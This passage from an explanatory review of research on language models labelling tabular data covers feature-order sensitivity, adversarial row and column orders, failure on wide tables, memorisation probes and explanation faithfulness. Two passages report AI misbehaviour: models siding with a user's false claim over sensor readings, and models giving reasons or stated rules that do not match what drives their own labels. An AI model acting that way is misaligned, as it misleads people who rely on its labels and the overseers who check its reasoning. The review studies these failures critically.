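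All three show a U shape. The first and last examples get more attention than those in the middle, as described earlier, and so do the first and last features within each example. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the features, whichever ones landed at the ends got the extra attention, so the attention depends on a feature's position and not on the feature itself. A model that relied more on the features at the ends would change its predictions when the order changed, and shuffling did change Llama's average error, by 5 percent with ten examples and 10 percent with 20.

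Liu and colleagues call this a plausible explanation, and attention scores cannot support a much stronger claim. A token contributes its attention weight multiplied by a vector the network computes for it, so a token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its vector is close to zero. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that the first tokens of a text tend to attract attention even when they mean nothing. In addition, the measure covers only direct attention from the prediction to the examples, but information can also reach the prediction indirectly through other tokens.

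Establishing the cause would take an experiment. A researcher could change a variable's value and see whether the prediction moves more when the variable is at the end of the list than when it is in the middle. They could also force the attention to be even across positions and see whether shuffling the variables still changes the predictions, but Liu and colleagues report neither test.

### Average orders and worst orders

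The experiments so far used one or a few arbitrary orders, so they measure typical performance. They don't measure how bad the result can get if the order is unlucky or chosen to cause an error. If $q_i$ is the share of all possible orders under which a model labels patient $i$ correctly, then average-case accuracy is the mean of $q_i$ over all patients, and worst-case accuracy is the share of patients with $q_i = 1$. Worst-case accuracy is the earlier measure "right under every prompt" applied to every possible order.

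For four patients with $q$ equal to 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the average-case accuracy is 85 percent and the worst-case accuracy is 50 percent. The third patient counts as a failure in the worst case even though 90 percent of the feature orders give the right label.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, searched for worst cases, though not in label prediction. Their models received a whole table, typically about ten rows and five columns, and answered a question about its contents, such as which sports competition had the largest average attendance. They removed questions that depend on the order, such as those about the first row. For each remaining question they looked for the order of the rows and columns that does the most damage:

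$$(\pi_r^*, \pi_c^*) = \arg\min_{\pi_r,\, \pi_c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[M(A, \hat{A})\big]$$

Here $\pi_r$ and $\pi_c$ are the orders of the rows and columns, $\hat{A}$ is the model's answer under those orders, $A$ is the correct answer, and $M$ scores how well $\hat{A}$ agrees with $A$, from 0 to 1. The expectation averages over random variation in the model's answers. Gemini 2.5 assigned the scores without seeing the table, and its scores correlated well with human ratings (about 0.85 on 500 examples).

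A table with ten data rows and five columns has about 435 million orders, too many to try. The search, called Adversarial Table Permutation, therefore starts with "soft" orders, in which each position holds a weighted mixture of several columns or rows. Small changes to the weights produce small changes in the model's output, so the search can use gradients to make the correct answer less and less probable. A penalty pushes the mixtures towards real orders, and a final step picks the nearest real order. The whole search takes about ten seconds per question on one A100 graphics processor.

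The search needs access to the model's weights. For closed models, Dong and colleagues used an evolutionary search instead, which keeps the most harmful orders it has found and recombines them, with 30 calls to the model per question. These are the average scores on WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables:

| Model | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
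| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

In the attendance example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly named the State of Origin series when the table was in its original order. With the harmful order, it copied out the table with many wrong numbers and ended by giving the maximum as 62 instead of naming a competition.

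Column order mattered more than row order. Reversing the rows lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.95 to 0.91, while reversing the columns lowered it to 0.82. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because moving a column changes the text of every row, while moving a row leaves the text inside it intact. Changing both orders can lower the score further. On FeTaQA, a set of questions with sentence-long answers, the worst row order lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.02 and the worst column order by 0.05, but choosing both together lowered it by 0.19.

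In the table above, GPT-4o still scored 0.65 on the worst of 20 random orders. If each order had independently made it fail 22 percent of the questions, it would have answered fewer than 1 percent correctly in all 20, so most failures must fall on the same questions. For the two open models, the worst of 20 random orders was hardly worse than a single one, but a single one was much worse than the original order. This suggests that the original order was unusually good for these models. The order could have been informative, as Gardner and colleagues propose, or the models could have seen these Wikipedia tables in training.

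A random order does not always cause losses this large. Zhang and colleagues had newer models judge whether a table supports a claim, and shuffling the columns lowered accuracy only from 82.5 to 81.7 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 80.5 to 79.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. The losses may be smaller because checking a claim is easier than writing an answer, because they shuffled rows and columns separately, or because the models that Dong and colleagues tested are all old by late 2026.

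The scores are not a forecast for patients or loan files, because a question about a table requires finding the right cell among dozens, and an order that hides the cell does direct harm, whereas a label predictor weighs all the features of a single row. In both tasks, though, a test with one random order can miss much of the harm that a chosen order would do. For a short row, trying every order is enough to find the worst case. A hospital could label the heart patient under all 24 orders and check whether the answer changes.

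### Choosing an order on purpose

Noh, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *LBC*, come closest to such a test for labels. They picked two people from a table of credit-card applications and wrote each person's features in 100 random orders. The probability that their fine-tuned language model gave to the correct label varied enough to cross the decision threshold, so the same applicant could be approved or refused depending on the order of the features.

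One group of researchers tried to reduce sensitivity to feature order when a hospital or bank receives rows with features the model has never seen. They fine-tuned the model on half of the features. At test time, they put the new features first, then the familiar ones in exactly the order used in training, with a fixed phrase marking the start of each group. With this arrangement, the probabilities for the same applicants varied much less over 100 prompts.

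Part of that improvement is automatic, because the arrangement fixes the order of the familiar features and shuffles only the new ones, so the order varies less. A second experiment, on a table of faults in steel plates, is more convincing. Noh and colleagues left out the new features and gradually increased the share of familiar ones that were in the same order as in training. Accuracy, F1 and AUC all improved as the share rose.

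Putting the features back in a fixed order helps a model fine-tuned on rows in that order, but a model that works only from a prompt has no such order to return to. Noh and colleagues also tried their approach on GPT-3.5 with labelled examples in the prompt, and average accuracy on four tables rose from 62.5 to 66.7 percent. But they had replaced numbers with categories such as "Category 1" and added the marker phrases as well, so the gain can't be attributed to the order.

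Always using the same feature order is still sensible because it keeps a patient's label from changing for no reason, but it does not make the label right. If a patient would be labeled "yes" in 13 of the 24 orders and "no" in the other 11, the label depends on the order of the columns in the hospital's spreadsheet.

### Models built for tables

Tabular foundation models reduce this problem through a different design. In TabPFN, each cell exchanges information with the other cells in its row and column, rather than the model reading each row from left to right. This is meant to make the order unimportant. Liu and colleagues tested TabPFN on 100 simulated versions of their linear problem, and its average error still changed by between 0.2 and 3 percent when they reordered the variables, reordered the examples or rounded the numbers.

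The order of the variables had the largest effect on the error, at 2.8 percent with ten examples, 3.0 percent with 20, and 0.75 percent with 4,000. Liu and colleagues argue that even small changes are unacceptable, and compare TabPFN to a calculator whose sum depends on the order of the numbers. Their argument is fair in principle, but no user would notice the effect with 4,000 examples, because 0.75 percent of an error of 0.088 is less than 0.001, and the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 0.1.

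On real data, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* found that reordering the columns changed an average of 1.8 percent of TabPFN's labels across 49 tables. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used different tables, reordering changed 15 to 23 percent of the language models' labels. TabPFN's changes were concentrated on tables that were hard to label. On the most affected table, 22 percent of the labels changed, but only about 22 percent had been correct before the reordering.

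The study traces the remaining sensitivity to particular components by removing them, which gives it the kind of causal evidence that attention scores lack:

- **TabPFN** adds a signal to each pair of columns that depends on the pair's position. Setting the weights behind this signal to zero left accuracy at 85.4 percent.
- **TabICL**, in its first version, uses RoPE across the columns. Without it, the order has no effect at all, but average accuracy falls from 85.1 to 69.7 percent.
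- **TabICL's second version** also uses RoPE, and loses almost nothing without it. It still combines neighbouring columns, so its predictions are unaffected only when the whole list rotates, with columns from the end moving to the front.

The study describes the change to TabPFN as restoring exact invariance, but this holds at most when the columns move in their original pairs. In a check on synthetic data, free reordering still changed the predictions in all nine cases. Removing the signal moved predictions by no more than 0.001, too little to explain many flips. The pairing and a preparation step that processes the columns in order are more likely causes. Released models reduce the remaining effect of column order by averaging predictions over several orders.

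The large loss in the first version of TabICL shows that column position can be useful. One of the 49 tables describes a balance scale with four features: the weight on each side and its distance from the centre. If the left side has weight 1 at distance 2 and the right side has weight 3 at distance 4, the scale tips right. Swapping the sides makes it tip left, but both rows contain 1, 2, 3 and 4. All four features take the same values equally often, so a model that ignores column order and has no other way to tell the columns apart can't distinguish the two rows. Without RoPE, TabICL's accuracy on this table fell from 98.7 to 49.3 percent.

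A model can be insensitive to column order without losing accuracy, however. Mitra, another tabular foundation model, has no position encoding and treats all columns alike. Its labels stayed the same at least 99.5 percent of the time when the columns were reordered, with tiny differences due to rounding. Its accuracy was 86.0 percent, between that of TabPFN and that of the second version of TabICL. The study suggests that Mitra can do without position encoding because it receives the examples' labels from the first layer onwards, which would let it recognise a column by how its values relate to the labels.

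Because the prompt names each value, a language model has an easier way to tell columns apart than by position, which TabICL's first version relied on. The language model could distinguish the left weight from the right weight in any order.

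## Why the numbers constrain the label only weakly

A model that can tell the columns apart still has to combine their values. Cholesterol alone rarely shows whether a patient has heart disease. A good label depends on cholesterol, blood pressure, age and heart rate together, and on what happened to similar patients among the labelled examples. If the model combines the values poorly, the numbers leave several labels about equally plausible, and the choice may depend on an expectation drawn from the feature names, a copy of the table seen in training, the most common label, or other text in the prompt. A change of wording or layout is then more likely to change the answer.

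### Claude Opus 4.6 on bare numbers

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (August 2026), Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five explanations for this weakness on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Each prompt contained a whole small dataset as comma-separated text, with the training rows, their labels and the rows to classify. The column headings were 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the labels were whole numbers, so Opus had no meaningful names to use. It could write out an analysis before answering but could not run code or use any other tool.

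Eight conventional classifiers received the same data. To compare tables of different difficulty, the study rescales accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the commonest label}}{\text{accuracy of the best conventional method} - \text{accuracy of the commonest label}}$$

A score of 0 means the model did no better than always giving the most common label, and a score of 1 means it matched the best conventional method on the original data. Opus averaged 0.42 on the 11 tables in the main analysis, which have 4 to 60 columns. It labelled 64.3 percent of rows correctly.

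| Suspected cause | Test | Result for Opus |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from another in five steps | Gained 0.09 per step, the least of any method, and remained far behind the others |
| The text layout hides the columns | Add the correct label as an extra column | Found and copied it almost perfectly, with up to 60 columns |
| Long numbers split into many tokens | Round to 8, 4 or 1 decimal places | No change |
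| Too many rows to label at once | Send the test rows in two or four batches | 0.42 in one batch, 0.41 in two, 0.41 in four |
| Too many columns | Change the number of columns by random projection | Lost 0.009 per column, while no conventional method declined |

Garnelo and Czarnecki reject the first four causes and accept the last. The rejections are not equally secure. In the overlap test, they find the centres of two classes, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and move every row of class 1 along the line between them:

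$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + t\,\frac{c_1 - c_0}{\lVert c_1 - c_0 \rVert}$$

At one extreme, the centres of the two classes coincide. At the other, $t$ is just large enough for a single weighted sum of the columns to separate the classes perfectly. Even then, Opus got only about 40 percent of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common label to full accuracy, so overlap cannot be the main problem. The test does not show that overlap is harmless, though, because finding the right weighted sum also requires combining columns.

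The layout test shows that Opus can locate a column and copy from it. But a column of class codes may stand out among decimals, and copying one column is much easier than weighing thirty. The study used only one layout, so it cannot rule out that Opus would combine the columns better with another. The batch test also has a gap, because its smallest batches held roughly 8 to 35 rows, whereas a hospital would normally send one patient at a time.

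### More columns, same information

A random projection replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, using weights drawn at random:

$$z_j = \sum_{i=1}^{D} r_{ji}\, x_i \qquad j = 1, \ldots, k$$

Here $D is the original number of features and $k$ is the new number of columns. Such projections roughly preserve the distances between rows if $k$ is large enough (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). A larger $k$ retains some information that a smaller $k$ loses, so a method that learns from the data should perform as well or better as columns are added.

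All eight conventional methods did. Opus got worse on every table, and with about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most tables than always choosing the most common label.

Real tables with many columns might differ from narrow ones in other ways, so Garnelo and Czarnecki repeated the test on 20 synthetic tables that start with two columns. Suppose a row is (3, 5). Four random weighted sums might turn it into

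$$\begin{aligned} 0.2 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 5 &= 4.1 & \quad 0.9 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 5 &= 0.7 \\ -0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 5 &= -1.0 & \quad 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 5 &= 3.3 \end{aligned}$$

The first two sums are enough to recover 3 and 5, so the other two add no information. The study expanded the tables in this way to as many as 64 columns. The conventional methods stayed level or improved again, but Opus quickly got worse. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the information in each row stayed the same while the number of columns grew.

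More columns also make the prompt longer, and length might be the real cause. Opus's almost perfect copying of the label column from prompts that averaged 33,000 tokens suggests otherwise, as does the fact that rounding shortened the prompts considerably without helping. Neither result is conclusive, because copying is an easy task. A better test would keep the prompt length fixed by removing training rows as it added columns, and would give the conventional methods the same reduced data.

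### Two columns and many

With two columns, Opus predicts well enough that its method is recognisable. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave it 60 labelled points and asked it to label a grid of 400 others. They did this ten times for each of the 20 synthetic tables, took the majority label at each grid point, and compared the resulting maps with those of 252 conventional classifiers.

The closest match to Opus was a Gaussian process, a method in which nearby examples influence a prediction more than distant ones. It agreed with Opus on 91.6 percent of grid points. Copying the label of the nearest example gave 91.0 percent agreement. Most disagreements were near the boundaries between classes. Distance-based methods were also the best match for Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

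On the real tables and two wide synthetic ones, the 30 classifiers closest to Opus agreed with it on 64.0 to 64.8 percent of rows. The best of them agreed with Opus about as often as the true labels did.

Opus might still be following an ordinary method and guessing more often as columns are added. To check, the study replaced some of each classifier's predictions with the commonest label. The share replaced in a table with $d$ columns was

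$$z_d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a d + b)}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ tuned separately for each classifier to match Opus as closely as possible. Among the 30 closest classifiers, agreement rose by 0.38 percentage points on average and by 0.64 at most. This particular kind of guessing does not explain Opus's labels.

The 64.8 percent is harder to interpret than the 91.6 percent because Opus ran at temperature 1. A majority over ten runs removes much of the random variation from the two-column maps, but the labels for the wider tables come from single runs. If Opus gives a row its usual label only 65 percent of the time, no fixed classifier can agree with it more often than that. Garnelo and Czarnecki do not report how often Opus agrees with itself, so the 64.8 percent ceiling may partly reflect noise. Asking Opus for its rule does not help much, since the rules it states often do not fit the data.

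Opus was also the only model tested on tables with more than two columns, and stronger models have appeared since. The tables are small, partly because 100,000 rows of 20 columns would need about 16 million tokens, far more than Opus accepts. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies and, with Czarnecki, wrote the white paper on Nexus, a model built for tables. The study recommends such models, a conclusion that favors the company. However, the paper includes the full prompt and the code for the synthetic tables, so others can check the result.

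### What rounding shows about tokens

A common explanation for poor results with numbers is that the tokenizer splits them into fragments that do not show how large the numbers are. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) apply this explanation to motion sensors and suggest that an acceleration of 0.2801 may lose its meaning when the tokenizer splits it.

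Rounding the data made no difference for Opus, which suggests that long strings of fragments were not the main obstacle. The conventional methods did equally well with the rounded data, so rounding had not removed much useful information.

That is evidence against long decimals being the problem, but the tokenisation account is broader. A rounded number is still a string of tokens, and rounding decimals doesn't change a value such as 3125. The two-column results are better evidence against the broader account, because Opus must have recovered the approximate sizes of the numbers from their tokens to label points much as a nearest-neighbour method does.

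A weaker version of the account might still be true. Opus could misread each number slightly, with little effect on two columns and a serious effect on thirty. But in the expanded synthetic tables the extra columns repeat the same information, so independent errors should partly cancel for a method that combines the columns well. Opus did worse with the repetition, which is indirect evidence that the problem is more in how it combines the columns than in how it reads the numbers. A direct test would replace every value with its rank on a scale from 1 to 9, so that each is a single token, and then repeat the projections.

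### A complexity threshold

Grushina and colleagues also connect failure to dimension, but they use *intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a table's rows vary, however many columns the table has. They advise using a language model without examples when this number is below about 9, and collecting labelled data when it is higher.

The threshold comes from the 35 synthetic tables in TabLens. Random neural networks supplied the labels, and the tables have seven levels of difficulty. These are the average AUCs without labelled examples at three of the levels:

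| Features | Layers in the network | Intrinsic dimension | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.608 | 0.602 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.3 | 0.596 | 0.561 |
| 50 | 9 | 32.4 | 0.526 | 0.516 |

By the second level, about half of the decline has happened for Qwen3-14B and only 0.012 of 0.082 for GPT-4o-mini, although Grushina and colleagues write that nearly all of it has. The figures show a gradual decline with no clear break at 9.

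These prompts contained no feature names, task description or examples, so nothing in them indicated which rows belonged to class 1, and no method could have predicted the labels better than chance. The scores are above 0.5 because the study replaced AUCs below 0.5, and this replacement can also produce the decline.

Suppose the model scores each row by simply adding up its values, while the true label depends on a weighted sum with random weights. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two sums. For normally distributed features, the AUC after replacement is

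$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{|\rho|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two unrelated sums of five features are often correlated by chance, with $|\rho|$ averaging about 0.37. With 50 features, the average drops to about 0.11, and the expected AUC falls from about 0.67 to about 0.55, although the model has no information about the labels in either case. The threshold may therefore reflect the scoring method more than any property of language models.

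The results with labelled examples are more informative. Examples gave a significant improvement only at the easiest level, with five features, which resembles Opus's results. But the number of features and the depth and width of the network all increase together in these tables, and TabPFN-3 Plus also did worse at the harder levels, so a more complicated rule could explain the decline. Garnelo and Czarnecki's projections avoid this problem, since no conventional method did worse as the number of columns grew. Their expanded tables also have an intrinsic dimension of about 2, whether they have 2 columns or 64. Opus still failed on the wide versions, so a low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee that a language model can use the numbers.

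### Names and the commonest label

Feature names can make up for a model's poor combining of feature values. The employee satisfaction table that Sanatizadeh and colleagues used has 64 features, 60 of them numeric, more than any of the real tables given to Opus. Their GPT-4o system still ranked employees well, with an AUC of 0.84 even without examples.

A likely reason is that the features have names and mostly concern things such as pay, managers and job security. From the names, a model can predict that employees who rate these things highly will be satisfied, so it can rank people by a rough reading of their ratings without working out 60 weights from the data. The finding about the number of columns therefore applies most clearly to tables whose column names are uninformative.

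The same dependence on names and descriptions is a weakness when the model's expectation is wrong. On the postpartum depression table, the system's AUC without examples was 0.53, while AutoGluon's was almost perfect, so the features clearly determine the label. But the label records whether the mother felt anxious, which the dataset's creators treat as a stand-in for depression. GPT-4o may have predicted depression instead of anxiety. Retrieved examples show what the label records, which may be why they helped so much on this table.

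A model that has neither useful numbers nor a clear expectation can default to the most common label. Without examples, the system labelled every mother in the postpartum test positive, which was correct for 65 percent of them. It also labelled every student positive in the table on the use of AI tools.

Sanatizadeh and colleagues treat this as the model collapsing onto the majority class, but their choice of threshold may have contributed. They report a "best" probability threshold for each table, and in both cases it was 0.10, so almost any score counted as positive. If the scores contain no information, the F1 for a class with prevalence $\pi$, when the system labels a share $q$ of rows positive at random, is

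$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi q}{\pi + q}$$

F1 is highest at $q = 1$, so a threshold chosen to maximise it would label everyone positive. The AUCs near 0.5 show that the scores were uninformative, but not that GPT-4o itself preferred the positive label.

### Recognising a table from training

Many popular tables appear with their labels in tutorials and code repositories, and so in the text that language models learn from. A model may therefore recall a row's label without inferring it from the values. This *memorisation* can make a model look better at using numbers than it is. Sanatizadeh and colleagues cite research by Bordt and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced parts of classic tables such as Iris word for word.

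Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for memorisation by withholding one class. For a heart disease table, the prompt would contain only healthy patients, all labelled 0, and the test rows would be patients with the disease. A conventional classifier that has never seen the label 1 answers 0 every time and scores zero, as all eight conventional methods did. Opus recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for breast cancer and iris flowers, and largely for wines and banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki concluded that Opus had memorised all four tables, so they dropped them.

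Memorisation is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The instruction in the main experiments mentions both class 1 and class 0. If the probe used the same instruction, a model given only class 0 training examples could label the test rows class 1 because they differ from those examples and class 1 is the only other class mentioned. This would work best where the classes are easy to tell apart, as they are in all four of these tables.

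Swapping the codes would distinguish the two explanations. If the published table codes the disease as 1, the researcher would recode it as 0, recode healthy as 1, and show the model only healthy patients. For a patient with the disease, a model recalling the published label would output 1, and a model inferring the missing class would output 0. The result also matters for the main finding, because the breast cancer table has 30 columns. If Opus classified it by inference, the table is an exception to the rule that Opus fails on wide tables.

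In a different probe, Grushina and colleagues asked three models whether they recognised each of the 24 older tables, then had GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B fill in missing cells of the ones they recognised. They scored each model by the share of cells it got right, minus the share that random draws from the column would get right.

For GPT-4o-mini on the income table Adult, the difference was 53.0 − 38.5 = 14.5 points, which the study classes as a likely leak. For Qwen3-14B on a table of telephone customers, it was 5.6 points, which the study classes as suspicious. No other table showed a sign of memorisation.

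Negative results from memorization tests are hard to trust. On a breast cancer table, Qwen3-14B filled in 1 percent of cells correctly, while random draws would have gotten 38 percent right. A model with no memory of the table should do about as well as random draws, so something else probably went wrong, such as the format of the replies. A model might also remember which patients had cancer without remembering their measurements. Positive results can also mislead, because a model can sometimes work out a missing cell from the rest of the row without having seen the table before.

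### Old tables and new ones

A simpler check is to compare tables published before a model's training data ends with tables published afterwards. Sanatizadeh and colleagues did this with five well-known tables, including Titanic and Adult, and six that they describe as newer than GPT-4o's training data. The average AUCs were:

| Predictor | Five old tables | Six new tables | New tables without students' AI tools |
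|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o system, no examples | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o system, retrieved examples | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The last column leaves out the table on which every method was close to chance. With retrieved examples, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of AutoGluon on the old tables and well behind on the new ones. Sanatizadeh and colleagues see this as a sign that memorisation explains much of GPT-4o's success on the old tables.

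The most suspicious result is again on Adult. With a few random examples, the GPT-4o system labelled 96.0 percent of people correctly, compared with 84.3 percent for AutoGluon fitted to the whole training set. General knowledge about incomes can hardly explain such high accuracy. Having memorised the table should also help without examples, but without them the system labelled only 78.7 percent correctly. Perhaps the examples helped GPT-4o recognise the table, or some information about the test rows reached the prompt.

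TabLens shows a similar drop, which Grushina and colleagues attribute to harder data. GPT-4o-mini's AUC without examples fell from 0.731 on the 24 older tables to 0.664 on the 8 newer ones. TabPFN-3 Plus, given 16 examples, fell from 0.736 to 0.693. GLM-4.7 Flash's AUC also fell, by 0.06, even though the model is recent enough that it may have seen the newer tables in training. The drops for TabPFN-3 Plus and GLM-4.7 Flash both fit the harder-data explanation.

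These figures do not rule out a small effect of memorisation. By them, GPT-4o-mini lost 0.024 more than TabPFN-3 Plus, but in the running text TabPFN-3 Plus falls from 0.772 to 0.695, which is more than GPT-4o-mini lost. Which model lost more depends on which figures are right, and eight tables are too few to settle it.

The new tables used by Sanatizadeh and colleagues were about as easy as the classic ones for AutoGluon, which learned from the full training set, and easier if the students' table is left out. They may still have been harder for GPT-4o, which had at most ten examples and relied on general knowledge for the rest. Medical knowledge helps to predict diabetes from glucose, but it may be little use for an unusual label such as the one in the postpartum table. A model could therefore do better on the classic tables without having memorised any rows.

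The dates are also less clean than the design requires, because the study's reference list dates two of the "new" tables, on student depression and postpartum depression, to 2023. Three others are private, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have seen them. With retrieved examples, its AUC still came close to AutoGluon's on two of these, employee satisfaction and rents. Memorisation is evidently not necessary for a good result, though it may have raised the scores on the classic tables.

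Several experiments could separate memorisation from difficulty:

- **Disguise the old tables.** Converting units and adding a little noise would keep the medical meaning but make it harder to match a published row. A large drop for the language model, with none for AutoGluon, would point to memorised rows. Removing the feature names would not work as a disguise, because it also removes general knowledge.
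- **Collect new rows for an old table.** A hospital could record the classic heart disease features for new patients. The task would be almost the same, but no model could have seen the answers.
- **Match tables for difficulty.** Researchers could pair old and new tables on which a conventional method does equally well with the same ten examples, and see whether the language model still does worse on the new ones.

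### When the text contradicts the numbers

Prompts often contain text besides the row, such as a doctor's note or a remark from the patient. If the numbers have little influence, the label may depend mostly on this text. In the eight TabLens tables that mix free text with ordinary columns, GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.687 with the text alone, 0.640 with the ordinary columns alone and 0.677 with both. The ordinary columns alone gave better than chance predictions, but adding them to the text did not improve the AUC.

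Zhang, Qin and Chen tested direct contradictions. In their example, a smartwatch records the motion of someone walking while the wearer claims to be sitting at a desk. The model sees the readings and the claim, and chooses among four possible answers. The readings always support the correct answer and the claim always supports a wrong one. The study covers four open models with 4 to 35 billion weights and 252 contradictions:

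| Data | Followed the readings | Followed the user | Chose another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion statistics | 0–2% | 90–100% | 0–9% |
| Smart-home event logs | 8–38% | 62–92% | 0–6% |
| Health measurements | 5–55% | 0–15% | 30–83% |

The ranges are across models. The motion data consist of 14 entries such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". The health data are much easier to interpret because each value is given with the person's normal level, for example a resting heart rate of 95 against a baseline of 65.

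Training to be agreeable is unlikely to fully explain why the models sided with the user. One of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, had no such training and still followed the user in about 90 percent of the motion cases. All four models also followed the user far less often on health data.

To see why the motion readings had so little effect, Zhang, Qin and Chen measured how adding them changes the network's final internal state. Only a small part of any such change can affect the scores of the four answers. If $\delta$ is the change in direction and $\Pi$ keeps only the part that matters for the answers, the measure is

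$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\lVert \Pi\,\delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

A change in a random direction would give about 0.03 to 0.04 in these models. The motion readings gave 0.03 to 0.08, and the users' claims gave 0.07 to 0.17. The readings changed the internal state, but mostly in ways that did not affect the answer.

The study also pushed the internal state towards the correct answer and away from the user's. This corrected 80 percent of the wrong answers, while random pushes of the same size corrected none. The push was in the direction that raises one answer's score relative to the other's, so the result confirms how the network turns its final state into an answer but does not explain why the readings contributed so little.

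It may also be wrong to say that the models "trusted" the user over the sensor, because two of them could barely interpret the readings. Without any contradictory claim, these two chose the correct answer only 29 and 41 percent of the time across all the data, when guessing would give 25 percent. A claim in plain English was then the only evidence they could use. Suppressing the user's influence raised accuracy on the motion data from at most 2 percent to between 22 and 28 percent, which is about what guessing would give.

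The prompts contained no labelled examples either, and few people could recognise walking from 14 unexplained statistics. The health data are more comparable to a patient's record. On these data, the models seldom followed the user, but Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B chose an answer that neither the user nor the measurements supported in 83 and 75 percent of cases, respectively. These two models therefore usually failed to follow the measurements even when the text had little influence on them.

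All four models are small, the readings are computer-generated, and the users' claims follow fixed templates, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current large model would do with a real patient. A hospital can check its own system by adding a sentence that contradicts the measurements, such as "the patient reports feeling perfectly healthy", and counting how many labels change. Unlike reordering the features, this adds evidence, so some changes may be justified. But if the labels follow the sentence even when the measurements are alarming, the measurements have little influence on the labels.

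## Justifications that do not match the data or the prediction

A doctor who sees the label "yes" for the heart patient may ask why. The model will almost always supply a reason, but the reason is more generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to whatever produced the label. It can go wrong in three ways:

- **It misreports the row.** The model cites "a cholesterol of 290", but the patient's cholesterol is 245.
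- **It asserts a pattern that the data do not support.** The model claims that heart disease is more common above a cholesterol of 240, but the hospital's records show no difference.
- **It does not govern the model's labels.** The model cites cholesterol, but it would have answered "yes" at any cholesterol level.

A reader can check the value by looking at the row, but checking the pattern requires records of patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. To check whether the cholesterol value influenced the label, someone has to change it in the prompt and run the model again to see whether the label changes.

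A reason can pass any two of these checks and fail the remaining one. In each case below, the patient's cholesterol is 245 and the model answers "yes":

| Stated reason | Hospital's records | Model's label when only cholesterol changes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cholesterol is 290, which is above 240" | Disease is much more common above 240 | Switches from no to yes at 240 | The value |
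| "Cholesterol is 245, which is above 240" | Disease is no more common above 240 | Switches from no to yes at 240 | The pattern |
| "Cholesterol is 245, which is above 240" | Disease is much more common above 240 | Yes at every level | The influence on the label |

The same sentence appears twice with different faults, so a reader can't identify the fault from the sentence alone. An expert is least likely to notice that a stated reason had no influence on the label, because the value is correct and the cut-off is sound. The harm comes with the next patient, who is labelled "yes" despite a cholesterol of 180.

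*Faithfulness* is how well a stated reason describes what determines the model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. If a model's prediction changes when cholesterol crosses 240, a reason based on that cut-off is faithful even if the cut-off has no medical value. A reason that mentions cholesterol is unfaithful if cholesterol doesn't affect the model's predictions, even if every fact in the reason is true.

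In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) score how well a model's explanations match the information that affects its answers. They remove one piece of information from a question at a time, measure how much the model's answers shift, and count how often its explanations cite that piece. The score is the correlation between the two, so it is 1 if the explanations cite each piece in proportion to its effect. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, but the margins of error are too wide to rank them.

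One of these questions describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state when she reached the hospital affected Claude's answer most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect. These results come from old models answering questions in prose. Five other studies examine the same problem in tables, but they cover patterns and faithfulness, and none measures how often a model misreports a row.

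### Drawing the rule that a model states

Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label points in their 20 synthetic two-column tables and to state its rule. For each table, the prompt contained 160 labelled points and 40 points to label. In a single reply, Opus gave the 40 labels, an explanation in words, and the rule as a line of code. For example, if one class fills a circle, a correct rule would test whether $x_0^2 + x_1^2$ is below some number. Garnelo and Czarnecki ran the code across the whole plane to draw the boundary it implies, then compared that boundary by eye with the true structure of the data.

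| Labels match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

Even with two columns, the rule Opus stated did not match the data on 14 of the 20 tables. There is less evidence that the rules also failed to match Opus's own labels. On four tables the labels were largely right and the rule was wrong, so the rule can't have produced the labels. On the ten tables where both were wrong, the rule might still describe the wrong labels accurately. Garnelo and Czarnecki write that Opus states rules "that its own predictions do not follow", but only the four tables with largely correct labels show this directly.

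They could have settled the other ten with the replies they already had. If $r$ is the stated rule and $\hat{y}_i$ is the label that Opus gave to point $i$, the share of labels that follow the rule is

$$\text{rule agreement} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i) = \hat{y}_i\right]$$

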